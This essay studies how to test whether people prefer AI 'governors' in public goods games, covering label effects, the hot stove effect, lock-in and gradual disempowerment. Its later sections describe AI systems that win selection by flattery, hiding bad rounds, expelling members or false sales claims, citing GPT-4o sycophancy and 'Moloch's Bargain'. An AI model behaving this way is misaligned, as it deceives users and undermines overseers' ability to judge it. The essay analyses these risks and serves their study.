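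Lotteries among applicants need more care with governors than with schools. Suppose A and B have identical rules, and seven equally generous players apply for six places under A. The loser has to join five cautious players under B. Although the lottery made her comparable to the winners, she earns 13.6 tokens a round and they earn 29.6, because her companions are more cautious than theirs. School lotteries also have this problem, since a New York pupil who wins a place gets the school's other pupils along with its teachers.

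The solution is to assign whole groups to governors at random. If twelve people apply to A, the organiser can divide them at random into two groups of six and put one group under each governor. Both groups then consist of people who wanted A. Those placed under B may be disappointed and contribute less at first, so the comparison should run for more than a few rounds. Repeating the comparison with people who applied to B shows whether each governor suits its own applicants or one governor is better for both sets of applicants.

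## First impressions: labels, expectations and early rounds

Even if both governors have the same mix of members, people may choose the worse one because they know too little about either. In the first round they have only a label, perhaps a description, and their own expectations. After a few rounds they have some experience, but one unlucky round can make up most of it. A neutral label helps with first-round choices but doesn't reduce the effect of an unlucky round on later ones.

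### Choosing an algorithm unseen

Chugunova and Luhan had 192 people choose between a human and an algorithm before seeing either decide anything. The participants first earned tokens by tossing a virtual coin (luck), counting zeros in grids of digits (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The experimenters then put them in pairs, showed them what both had earned, and asked who should redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, the computer applied one of their choices at random.

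The human was a stranger with no stake in the result who was told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated 506 people who had answered a survey about fair divisions. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of those people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same 76% of the time.

Each participant chose six times, with a different partner each time, and saw the decisions only at the end. Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time.

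A wish to avoid bias doesn't seem to explain why participants chose the algorithm. In some sessions, everyone, including the human who might divide their tokens, could see which of two paintings the others preferred. Even a trivial difference like this can lead people to favour their own side. If participants chose the algorithm because it was impartial, its share should have been higher in these sessions, but it was 63.9% with this information and 63.3% without it.

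The descriptions may explain part of the preference. Participants compared one stranger's opinion with a rule based on several hundred opinions, so some may have cared more about the larger sample than about having a machine decide. The researchers found no link between people's choices and their attitudes to risk, which is some evidence against this explanation.

After seeing the decisions, participants rated their satisfaction with them and their fairness on seven-point scales. On both scales, the same person rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's, after the researchers accounted for how each decision affected that person's tokens. It made no difference whether people had got the kind of decision-maker they asked for.

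The result is less certain for fairness than for satisfaction. According to the summary of Chugunova and Luhan's 2022 working paper, people judged the decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's. This is based on a comparison across all participants, including some who had no choice of decision-maker. The fairness gap in that comparison was 0.12 points and could easily have been chance. The journal version emphasises the comparison within the same person, where the gap was 0.24 points and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both versions report both comparisons.

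People therefore chose the algorithm by a wide margin but rated the human slightly higher. Nobody chose again after seeing the decisions, so it is unclear whether the algorithm would have kept its lead. The choices also predate ChatGPT's release, and the word "algorithm" may raise different expectations now.

### When a label changes the results

A label can also change how people behave, and therefore how well a group does. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Every player was human, but in some groups the experimenters told each player that the other three were machines. This deception let them measure the effect of the label alone, since real machines might have played differently from people.

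People paid in less when they believed they were playing with machines. The size of the gap depended on what players could see and do:

| What players could see or do | How much less they paid in with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See what each player paid in | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| Also reward one another | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
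| Also fine one another | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| Also reward or fine one another | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Only the combination of rewards and fines removed the gap. Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, formed after they saw the data. Players who received rewards from supposed machines often tried paying in less, apparently to see whether the rewards would continue, but stopped when they could also be fined.

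All four members of a group given the false label expected to play with machines and gave less, so each saw the group give little. With a multiplier of 1.6, if every member gives 3.2 tokens less (the middle of the first range), each earns about 1.9 tokens less per round.

The label in this experiment described the other players, so the experiment doesn't show that people contribute less under an AI governor. But if a governor's label did lower contributions, its members would earn less and have good reason to leave, so more experience wouldn't correct the label's effect. An organiser could detect this effect by running the same governor under two different labels and comparing members' contributions.

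### Expecting others to behave as before

People may also misjudge what a governor's rules will do. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue that voters may be partly to blame for bad policies because they underestimate how much a new policy will change people's behaviour.

Suppose all twelve players live without fines, keep everything and earn 20 tokens each. A new governor offers to take one token for every token withheld. Someone who imagines that everybody will carry on as before expects to lose all 20 tokens to the fine. Someone who imagines that everybody will respond expects 32. If a fraction *s* of the twelve pay in everything and the rest pay in nothing, each member ends the round with

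$$32s$$

tokens, whether or not they contributed. This is more than 20 only if at least eight of the twelve respond. A player who expects only seven to respond will turn down a governor that could have raised her earnings by 60%.

The same mistake can make a bad change look good. If a group already cooperates under fines, abolishing them seems harmless to anyone who assumes the others will keep contributing.

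Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, measured how much the design of a rule affects this kind of resistance. Participants voted between an inefficient set of rules and a reform that would improve welfare. Each group of voters saw one of three reforms:

| Reform | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| A tax resembling those that economists propose for harmful behaviour | 27.5% |
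| The tax with added "priority" incentives | 41.7% |
| Priority incentives alone | 70% |

The priority incentives make a reform attractive even to voters who misjudge how others will react. These voters accounted for most of the difference in support.

All three reforms would have improved welfare, yet support for them varied by more than 40 percentage points. An AI governor that relies on fines may likewise attract few people at first, because its benefits depend on fines changing behaviour and people don't expect them to. If so, the share of people who choose it should rise once they can see how its members respond.

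### Leaving after one bad round

Experience corrects a wrong expectation only if people stay long enough to gain that experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the name "hot stove effect" for a bias that arises when people repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, mentions the source of the name, a cat that jumped on a hot stove and afterwards would not jump even on a cold one.

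Suppose governor A pays a member 40 tokens in a good round and 20 in a bad one. Each member has a 40% chance of a good round, independently of the others, so A pays 28 on average. Governor B always pays 25. Everyone tries A first, and anyone who has a bad round moves to B permanently.

After one round, 60% of people have left A, the better governor, so at most 40% can stay with it. If the others also leave after their first bad round, 16% remain after two rounds and 1% after five. Nearly everyone ends up under B, although they would earn an average of 3 more tokens per round under A.

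Everyone in this example read their own results correctly. Those who left A had seen it yield 20 and B yield 25. People whose first round with A is lucky overestimate it, but they stay and eventually find out, while those whose first round is unlucky underestimate it, leave, and never find out. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell (2023) point out in *The Hot Stove Effect* that underestimates are therefore less likely to be corrected than overestimates, and that even a rational learner can have this bias.

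Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that some bias remains even when people return to the option they think is worse but choose it less often than the other, because they still collect less evidence about it.

Denrell and March show that the bias works especially against risky and unfamiliar options. In the example, B benefited from being steady. An AI governor that experiments with its rules in the early rounds could lose members before it has learned anything. Earnings under DeepMind's flower-field planner rose from game to game, and members of a governor like that could leave before they learned how to do well under it.

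### Publishing both governors' results

People who have left a governor can still learn about it if they can see how its members are doing. Suppose all twelve players start under A and the organiser publishes what each of them earned. Each player then has twelve results to go by instead of one. A's first-round average has a 77% chance of being above B's 25 tokens, a 14% chance of equalling it, and an 8% chance of being below it. A player who sees only her own result has a 60% chance of thinking A is worse.

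Published results also let people change their minds. Someone who left A after earning 20 can see that those who stayed are averaging about 28, and go back.

An experiment on trust supports this remedy. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* cites work by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, who explain that people underestimate how trustworthy others are because they avoid those they distrust and so never discover their mistake. In the experiment, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved, including those they had refused to trust, became less cynical than participants who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

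Publishing results helps much less if a good or bad round affects a whole group at once, as it might when a governor makes one decision for everybody. Twelve identical results are no more informative than one. After a bad first round, all twelve players might leave A, which would then have no results to publish. An organiser can prevent this by keeping a few people under each governor throughout the test, though those people give up some of their freedom to move.

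Sorting can still distort published earnings, so the organiser should also show how much each member paid in.

### Algorithm aversion after a mistake

A visible mistake might damage people's confidence in an AI governor more than in a human one. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Their participants were deciding whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts, whereas people under an AI governor are subject to its decisions.

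Chugunova and Luhan's experiment is closer to that position. They counted a decision as inconsistent if it followed no single principle of fairness, for example if it redistributed what people had earned by talent but not what they had won in the coin toss. Because the algorithm treated each task separately, 13% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions.

Inconsistent decisions lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points and perceived fairness by about 1.4, several times the effect of having an algorithm make the decisions. People accepted principles they disagreed with as long as the decision-maker applied them consistently. They reacted about as badly to inconsistency from a human as from the algorithm.

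That comparison is rough because humans made so few inconsistent decisions. The published figures are compatible with people penalising the algorithm by up to half a point more than the human on the satisfaction scale, or penalising the human by over a point more than the algorithm.

Other experiments suggest that people's reactions to AI depend on its role. Makovi and colleagues found that people remained reluctant to cooperate with partners they thought were machines, but distinguish this from an aversion to using algorithms for forecasts. When an AI was in charge, people obeyed a pointless rule as often when it came from ChatGPT as when it came from a human, and the Minecraft workers stayed motivated despite lower pay. Together with Chugunova and Luhan's results, these findings give little reason to assume that people will abandon an AI governor after its first error.

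But none of these experiments let people leave after seeing a mistake. An organiser comparing a human governor with an AI could have both make the same mistake, such as fining someone who had contributed everything, and count how many members leave each governor.

### What the remedies cost

Neutral labels, like DeepMind's "referee A" and "referee B", are the easiest way to keep labels from influencing people's choices. But a test that uses them can't predict what people would choose if they knew which governor was an AI. People may have good reasons to care which one is an AI, such as wanting a person they can hold responsible. An organiser can use neutral labels in half of the groups and accurate labels in the other half, but this takes about twice as many people to measure each choice share as precisely.

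Varying which governor people meet first can cancel out an advantage that comes from the order. Suppose 70% of people choose A after starting under A, and 50% choose it after starting under B. If the starting governor gains equally in both cases, A's share without that advantage would be 60%. But this corrects only the average, and individual players are no better informed than before. It also becomes harder to do with more governors, since three can appear in six orders and four in 24.

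A trial period requires people to live under each governor for a while before they choose. In the example of A and B, suppose people have to complete a trial under A and then stay only if their own average was above 25 tokens:

| Length of the trial under A | Share who stay with A |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 40% |
| 2 rounds | 64% |
| 5 rounds | 66% |
| 10 rounds | 83% |
| 30 rounds | 96% |

Even after ten rounds under each governor, about one person in six would choose the worse one. This trial would also take up 20 rounds of a 30-round test. During that time, people under a bad governor couldn't leave to protect themselves, so the organiser would need a rule for ending the trial early if a governor did serious harm.

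Repeated choice lets people correct a poor first guess, as they did in the 2006 experiment and its replication, but it also gives them more chances to leave too soon. In the example, only 1% of people are still under A after five rounds if they can leave after each one, compared with 66% if they choose only once, after the fifth. Denrell and March find that the bias weakens when people adapt more slowly. Letting people move every five rounds would help, but it would leave them under a bad governor for longer and cut the choices in a thirty-round test from 30 to six.

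An organiser can check for the hot stove effect by asking people who have left a governor what they think it pays. Those who left A after one bad round might say 20 tokens, when the true average is 28. The organiser could then offer them a temporary bonus for going back. Someone who expects 20 tokens from A and gets 25 from B would need a bonus of a little over 5 tokens a round to expect to gain by returning. The bonus would have to end before the next choice so that people didn't stay for the extra money.

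## Lock-in: when staying is not approval

A governor that has kept all its members for twenty rounds hasn't necessarily satisfied them. They might lose more by leaving than they would gain, or leaving might make sense only if others left too. They might also have grown so used to the governor that they no longer want what its rival offers.

### When leaving costs too much

Suppose a member has to pay 60 tokens to leave. With *T* rounds left, moving pays only if the rival is better by more than

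$$\frac{60}{T}$$

tokens a round. With 30 rounds left, a governor can therefore be 2 tokens a round worse than its rival and lose nobody. With 10 rounds left it can be 6 tokens worse, and in the last round 60. The final count, which is the one people usually quote, is the one that a fee distorts most.

A switching fee also preserves the initial split of players between the governors. If all twelve players begin under the worse governor, it wins twelve to none, whereas the two governors tie if six players begin under each. Players under the worse governor can't easily find out that the other is better, because trying it for a round and coming back costs 120 tokens.

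People may stay just to avoid the trouble of reconsidering. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, Handel (2014) describes his study of about 8,000 employees of a large American firm. The firm replaced most of its insurance plans and made everyone choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had. Two years into the new system, the price of the most comprehensive cover had risen by $2,000 relative to the alternatives.

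Employees who joined the firm that year had no default plan, and few of them chose the comprehensive cover. Many who had joined a year earlier still had it. The two groups, of about 1,500 people each, were almost identical in age, income and similar respects, so different tastes probably don't explain the gap. Handel estimates that inertia cost the average employee $2,032 a year. Enrolment figures alone would have made the comprehensive plan look far more popular than it was.

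### When nobody wants to move alone

Under the rules of the 2006 experiment, a player alone in an institution has nobody to share a pot with and earns 40 tokens. Suppose each member of a group earns 42 tokens but would earn 50 if they all moved together. Anyone who moves first would be alone and lose 2 tokens, so they all stay.

This trap is fairly easy to escape. If a second player follows one round later and both contribute well, the first mover soon recovers the 2 tokens. The trap is much harder to escape when a governor works better the more members it has.

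Suppose twelve players choose between two governors that each cost 60 tokens a round to run, and each governor's members split that cost equally. Before the cost, each member earns 52 tokens under governor A and 53 under governor B, so B is better for any given number of members. But if seven players start under A and five under B, A's members keep 43.4 tokens each and B's keep only 41. B's members then move to A, and all twelve end up with 47 tokens each, when they could have had 48 under B. If each player makes their first choice by flipping a coin, A starts with at least seven members 39% of the time.

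Once everyone is under A, two people who moved to B would earn 23 tokens each. At least eleven of the twelve would have to move together to gain anything.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled this process with technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily dislodge it. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track, where a gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more of its neighbours use it.

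An organiser can look for lock-in by running the same two governors, A and B, in many separate groups. If A attracts everyone in some groups and B attracts everyone in others, early luck probably decided the winner. With only a single group of twelve, the organiser would see a unanimous choice and couldn't tell whether luck had produced it.

### When people grow into a governor

Suppose governor A pays a member 30 tokens a round and decides how much she contributes. Governor B pays 28 and lets her decide. At first she would give up 5 tokens a round to make her own decisions, so B is worth 33 to her. The organiser starts her under A, and after twenty rounds she would give up only 1 token a round for that freedom. B is now worth 29 to her, so when she gets the chance to leave, she stays.

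Philosophers call a preference that adjusts to what is available an adaptive preference. It isn't always a mistake. Someone who no longer wants to decide every round may have discovered that deciding was a chore, in which case her later judgement is the better one, or she may have stopped minding a real loss. She would make the same choice either way, so her choice doesn't show which of these happened.

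*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which, after choosing between options, people valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they probably are when people first choose between two unfamiliar AI governors. Past investment can also keep people committed to a failing course of action.

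The protests over GPT-4o show how attached people can become to an AI system. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for example for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common such feelings were among all users.

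Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran the same 14 scripted conversations with GPT-4o and two later models, and scored 2,100 replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

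Users may therefore have missed the old model because it was familiar, not because it was better. But Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own automated tool, and they tested a smaller model than the GPT-5 that people first complained about. The protesters may also have valued tone or creativity, which an empathy score doesn't measure. The protests are weak evidence about which model served people better, though they are good evidence that users were attached to the old one.

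### What AI users would leave behind

People can usually open an account with another AI company in minutes, yet many do most of their work with one assistant. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. People who mainly used Google's Gemini reported the lowest barriers to switching, yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks this way, at 38%. They may have been satisfied, or they may never have thought about it, so making it easy to leave doesn't ensure that people reconsider.

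An assistant's memory of its user can make it harder to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that someone who switches has to teach a new system her preferences again, and that the loss can be emotional as well as practical when the history is personal.

Software developers who pay for AI models by use face a switching cost that is easier to measure. A provider can keep a processed copy of a long conversation and charge little to reuse it, while a new provider has to process it all from the beginning. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared two providers and found that, for the longest conversations, sending the history to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. Yet the new provider was 44% cheaper when both started from nothing. The extra charge applies mainly to the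 first message, so it works like the 60-token fee. A developer with only a few messages left to send would stay with the more expensive provider.

Letting people take their data with them should help in principle, but *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) considers the objection that most people won't bother, because existing export tools take several steps and produce large files in different formats, with no guidance on how to use them.

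AI agents might soon do the work of switching services for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will move records, payments and settings from one service to another, removing the lock-in that comes from hassle. People would still be locked in when the old service won't release their history or when other people refuse to move.

The same could apply to AI governors. If a governor gives better terms to members with a long record of contributing, a member who leaves starts again without a record. An organiser can avoid this by giving both governors the same record of each member. DeepMind's 2022 governor doesn't have this problem, because it ignores everything before the current round.

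### Who is left to complain

Staying would be less of a problem if dissatisfied members pressed the governor to improve, but the members most likely to do so may already have left. Hirschman worried about this because the people who care most about quality notice a decline first. One of his examples was state schools, which lose their most demanding critics when the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools.

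Suppose a governor corrects a bad rule if at least three members complain, and four of its twelve members would complain. If two of those four leave, only two complaints arrive and the rule stays. The governor still has ten of its twelve members and receives fewer complaints than before, so it looks successful by both measures.

Complaining also takes effort, and everyone benefits if it works, so members can leave it to others, just as they can free ride on the pot. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar temptation in voting. They had 76 groups of five people play a public goods game for 25 rounds, with 10 units of money per player per round. In most groups, members voted each round on whether the doubled pot should go to high contributors, to low contributors or to everyone equally. Voting was free in some groups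 and cost 1 or 3 units per vote in others.

| | Abstentions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No voting, equal shares | – | 3.88 |
| Voting is free | 2.4% | 6.99 |
| A vote costs 1 unit | 26.7% | 6.44 |
| A vote costs 3 units | 40.0% | 5.12 |

Salahshour and colleagues found that when a vote cost 3 units, abstainers in groups with both voters and abstainers earned 1.84 units more per round than voters, after subtracting the cost of voting. When abstaining paid off in one round, more people abstained in the next. Those who kept voting mostly still supported the rule that rewarded contributors, so counting only the votes cast would have shown steady support even as fewer people voted.

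This experiment charged people to vote, and it shows that a small fee can keep people from voting even when the outcome matters to them. Similarly, if members have to pay to complain about their governor, they may be unhappy even when few of them complain. Nobody in the experiment could leave, so it doesn't measure how many people an exit fee would keep under a bad governor.

Hirschman's answer to his worry was loyalty. Members who feel attached to an organisation stay longer and try to repair it before they give up. The possibility of leaving can also strengthen a complaint, because an organisation that needs members has reason to listen to someone who might go. Where results are public, as they were in the 2006 experiment, the first people to leave can show those who remain that they would do better elsewhere.

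The GPT-4o protests fit parts of both arguments. Users couldn't take the model to another company, so many complained. OpenAI restored it within days but retired it about six months later.

### When an institution no longer needs its members

Leaving puts pressure on an institution only if the institution loses something. Suppose the company behind a governor earns 5 tokens a round from each of its twelve members. If they all leave, it loses its entire income, 60 tokens. If AI workers bring in another 600 tokens a round, it loses only about 9%. The members are as free to leave as before, but the company can now afford to ignore them.

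Kulveit and colleagues made a version of this argument about whole societies in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". As Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI first replaces people as workers and economic decision-makers, and also comes to produce much of the culture that shapes what they want. Governments can then run without much participation from their citizens. Institutions that no longer depend on people slowly stop serving them, so this can happen without anyone seizing power, and it may be impossible to reverse.

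*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages might disappear, but replies that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. They would still decide what to buy, so producers would have to please them. The essay also argues that a small group of owners and officials gaining power is much more likely than everyone losing it, and that a gradual process leaves time to respond.

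This reply is weak for people who own little. They could still choose, but hardly anyone would lose money by ignoring their choice. A choice share counts each person equally, so an organiser can't tell from it whose departure the governor would notice.

Jedlička objects that people don't accept a decline passively. He criticises such scenarios for including the feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the feedback that would correct them, such as organised resistance. There are plenty of historical examples of resistance, but they come from times when governments and employers needed people's labour, and the argument is that this need will vanish.

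In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, some commenters argue that AI systems that really served people would warn them of a bad outcome and help them prevent it. Another commenter doubts this, because an AI that follows people's wishes may also follow their wish not to think about the future. Members who have adapted to a governor could likewise have an obedient AI adviser that never questions whether they should stay.

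If the argument is right, a test can still reveal which governor people prefer, but the result wouldn't give the governor's operator any reason to act on it. An organiser who expects competition to keep a governor in line after the test should find out how much the operator would lose if members left. One way to do this is to deliberately make leaving harder.

### Testing for lock-in

No single test detects all the reasons why people stay under a governor they might otherwise leave:

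| Test | Switching costs | Need to move together | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare newcomers with existing members | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay people to leave | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Make everyone choose afresh, free of charge | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Let groups move together | No | Yes | No |

Handel's method is to compare newcomers with existing members. If 80% of existing members live under governor A but only 40% of similar newcomers choose it, much of A's popularity probably comes from existing members staying put. Newcomers know less about the governors, so the organiser should show them results from both or give them a trial under each before they choose. This comparison doesn't detect a coordination problem, because newcomers also want to be where everyone else is.

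The organiser can measure how much people value staying by offering to pay them to leave. Suppose leaving costs 60 tokens, 20 rounds remain, and the organiser offers different sums to randomly chosen members. Someone who will leave only for 100 tokens or more values her governor at 2 tokens a round more than its rival, since she would have 40 tokens left after the fee to cover 20 rounds. Someone who will leave for as little as 40 tokens would lose 20 tokens by leaving, so she expects the rival to be 1 token a round better and had stayed because of the fee. The organiser should make the same offers under both governors, or the payments will favour one of them.

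To make everyone choose afresh, the organiser can cancel all memberships every ten rounds and waive the fee. If many more people switch in those rounds than in others, inertia or the fee had been holding them. But a fresh choice could also let a governor's most generous members leave all at once, and the governor would then collapse because of sorting even if its rules were good. Handel estimated that something similar would happen in a firm's health insurance if inertia fell by three quarters. Healthier employees would leave the comprehensive plan, its price would rise, and hardly anyone would keep it. Employees and the firm's insurance market together would be worse off by 8% of the average premium.

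Groups can move together if members make conditional promises in private, such as "I'll go to B if at least ten others do". The organiser carries out the moves only if enough people have promised, so nobody risks moving alone. In the example with running costs, eleven such promises would let the players leave A. If members understand the offer and few promise, they are more likely to be staying because they want to. The organiser also has to watch out for anyone left behind, who would have to pay A's whole running cost.

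Adaptation is the hardest form of lock-in to test for because the people affected sincerely want to stay. The organiser can randomly assign half the players to each governor, and later have everyone spend an equally long period under the other. If both halves then prefer the same governor, their starting point no longer matters much. If each half still prefers the governor it started with, further rounds of choice may only repeat the disagreement, and the organiser will have to compare the governors by what they did for their members.

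## Governors that aim to be chosen

People can misjudge even a governor that makes no special effort to attract them. The risk grows once choice share decides which governor survives, or which one its developers train further, because selection then favors any habit that attracts members. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

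A governor can become deceptive without anyone intending it. If a company tries twenty versions of a governor and keeps the one with the most members, it will select for habits that attract members, whether or not those habits help the members.

### Gaining members without serving them

Flattery is the easiest of these habits. A governor can tell all members in every round that they contribute more than their fair share. This changes nobody's earnings, but low contributors never hear criticism, and people who enjoy praise have a reason to stay.

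A governor can also use its members' tokens to make a good first impression on newcomers. If it has nine members, it can take 1 token from each and give a newcomer 9 extra tokens in her first round. She compares that round with what the rival pays and decides to stay, and from then on her tokens help fund the next newcomer's bonus. This works best where leaving is difficult, so the governor would also gain from charging an exit fee or hiding members' records from rivals.

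Other ways of getting chosen depend on what people can't see. A governor can pay its members with money taken from outsiders, as the doubling governor did. It can also publish only its good rounds. If it pays 40 tokens in half its rounds and 10 in the rest, the average is 25, but anyone who sees only the published rounds will expect 40.

A governor that chooses its members can look good even if all the published figures are correct. Imagine that governors A and B both share the pot equally, with the usual multiplier of 1.6. Each starts with six members, who pay in 20, 20, 16, 12, 4 and 0 tokens and never change their habits. A then expels its two lowest contributors, who have to join B. B's better contributors notice that A's members are earning more, and A lets them in:

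| | Members of A | Average earnings under A | Members of B | Average earnings under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 27.2 | 6 | 27.2 |
| After A expels two members | 4 | 30.2 | 8 | 25.7 |
| After B's four best contributors move to A | 8 | 30.2 | 4 | 21.2 |

A ends up with two thirds of the players, and its members earn 9 tokens more on average, although A and B have the same rules for sharing the pot. The twelve players still average 27.2 tokens. When A expelled the two members, the four who stayed gained 8 tokens each, and the other eight players lost 4 each.

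Tracking everyone who started under A doesn't reveal the problem. Just after the expulsions, A's original six members average 31.2 tokens and B's original six average 23.2, because the two members A expelled are now free riding on B's members.

Expelling people can also be good policy, because the threat of expulsion could make low contributors pay in more, which would raise the average for all twelve. An organiser should check that average and count how many people each governor turned away.

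### What users reward

Flattery has already caused trouble in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reaction.

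So users' approval probably helped cause the problem during training and helped hide it in the final check. OpenAI changed several things at once, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

Experiments suggest why ratings would push a model in this direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 people talk to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. The AI either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

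People whose AI took their side in a quarrel rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some of the harm fell on the other person, who had no say in the ratings.

These are stated preferences, since each participant used only one version of the AI and never chose between the two. The experiment also had no group that thought about the quarrel without an AI, so it can't show whether the flattering version was worse than no advice.

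*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group and reached a more reassuring result. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing savings and contributing to a public goods game. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary AI, or after talking to an AI instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

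The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more flattering AI had almost no effect on this gap. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the ordinary AI to push people further apart.

Participants rated the more flattering AI as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Their requests were closer to an actual choice than the ratings collected by Cheng and colleagues, because a small random share of participants got what they asked for.

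The two studies are compatible. People preferred an AI that took their side to one that disapproved of them, but people who already had an agreeable AI didn't want a more agreeable one. If the same is true of governors, a governor that never flatters its members could lose them to one that does, but a governor would gain little by flattering more than rivals that already flatter.

The market in late 2026 looks much like this. Competition for users has not removed flattery or made it steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

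### Training AI to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when winning is the explicit goal of training. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and on the audience's comments.

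The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another AI checked their messages against the original product description, biography or article:

| | Contests the trained model won against its original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
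| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, but most of the increases were small. The rate nearly tripled in Qwen's posts, but about 95% of them were still accurate. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training on popularity doesn't always reduce honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers.

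El and Zou used a simulated audience, but they also showed real people 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 pairs (56%), close to what the simulation had predicted.

Neither audience could check a claim or lose anything by believing it. A governor's members can better judge claims about their own earnings, which they see every round. But they are in much the same position as these audiences when the governor describes how it treats outsiders or what it does with their records.

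### Entering many versions and publishing the best

An operator can also exploit people's choices without training on them. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

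Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates quality because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company exploits this random variation when it publishes only its best score. LMArena's stronger point was about the size of the advantage, which it estimated at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the advantage disappears as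 new votes arrive.

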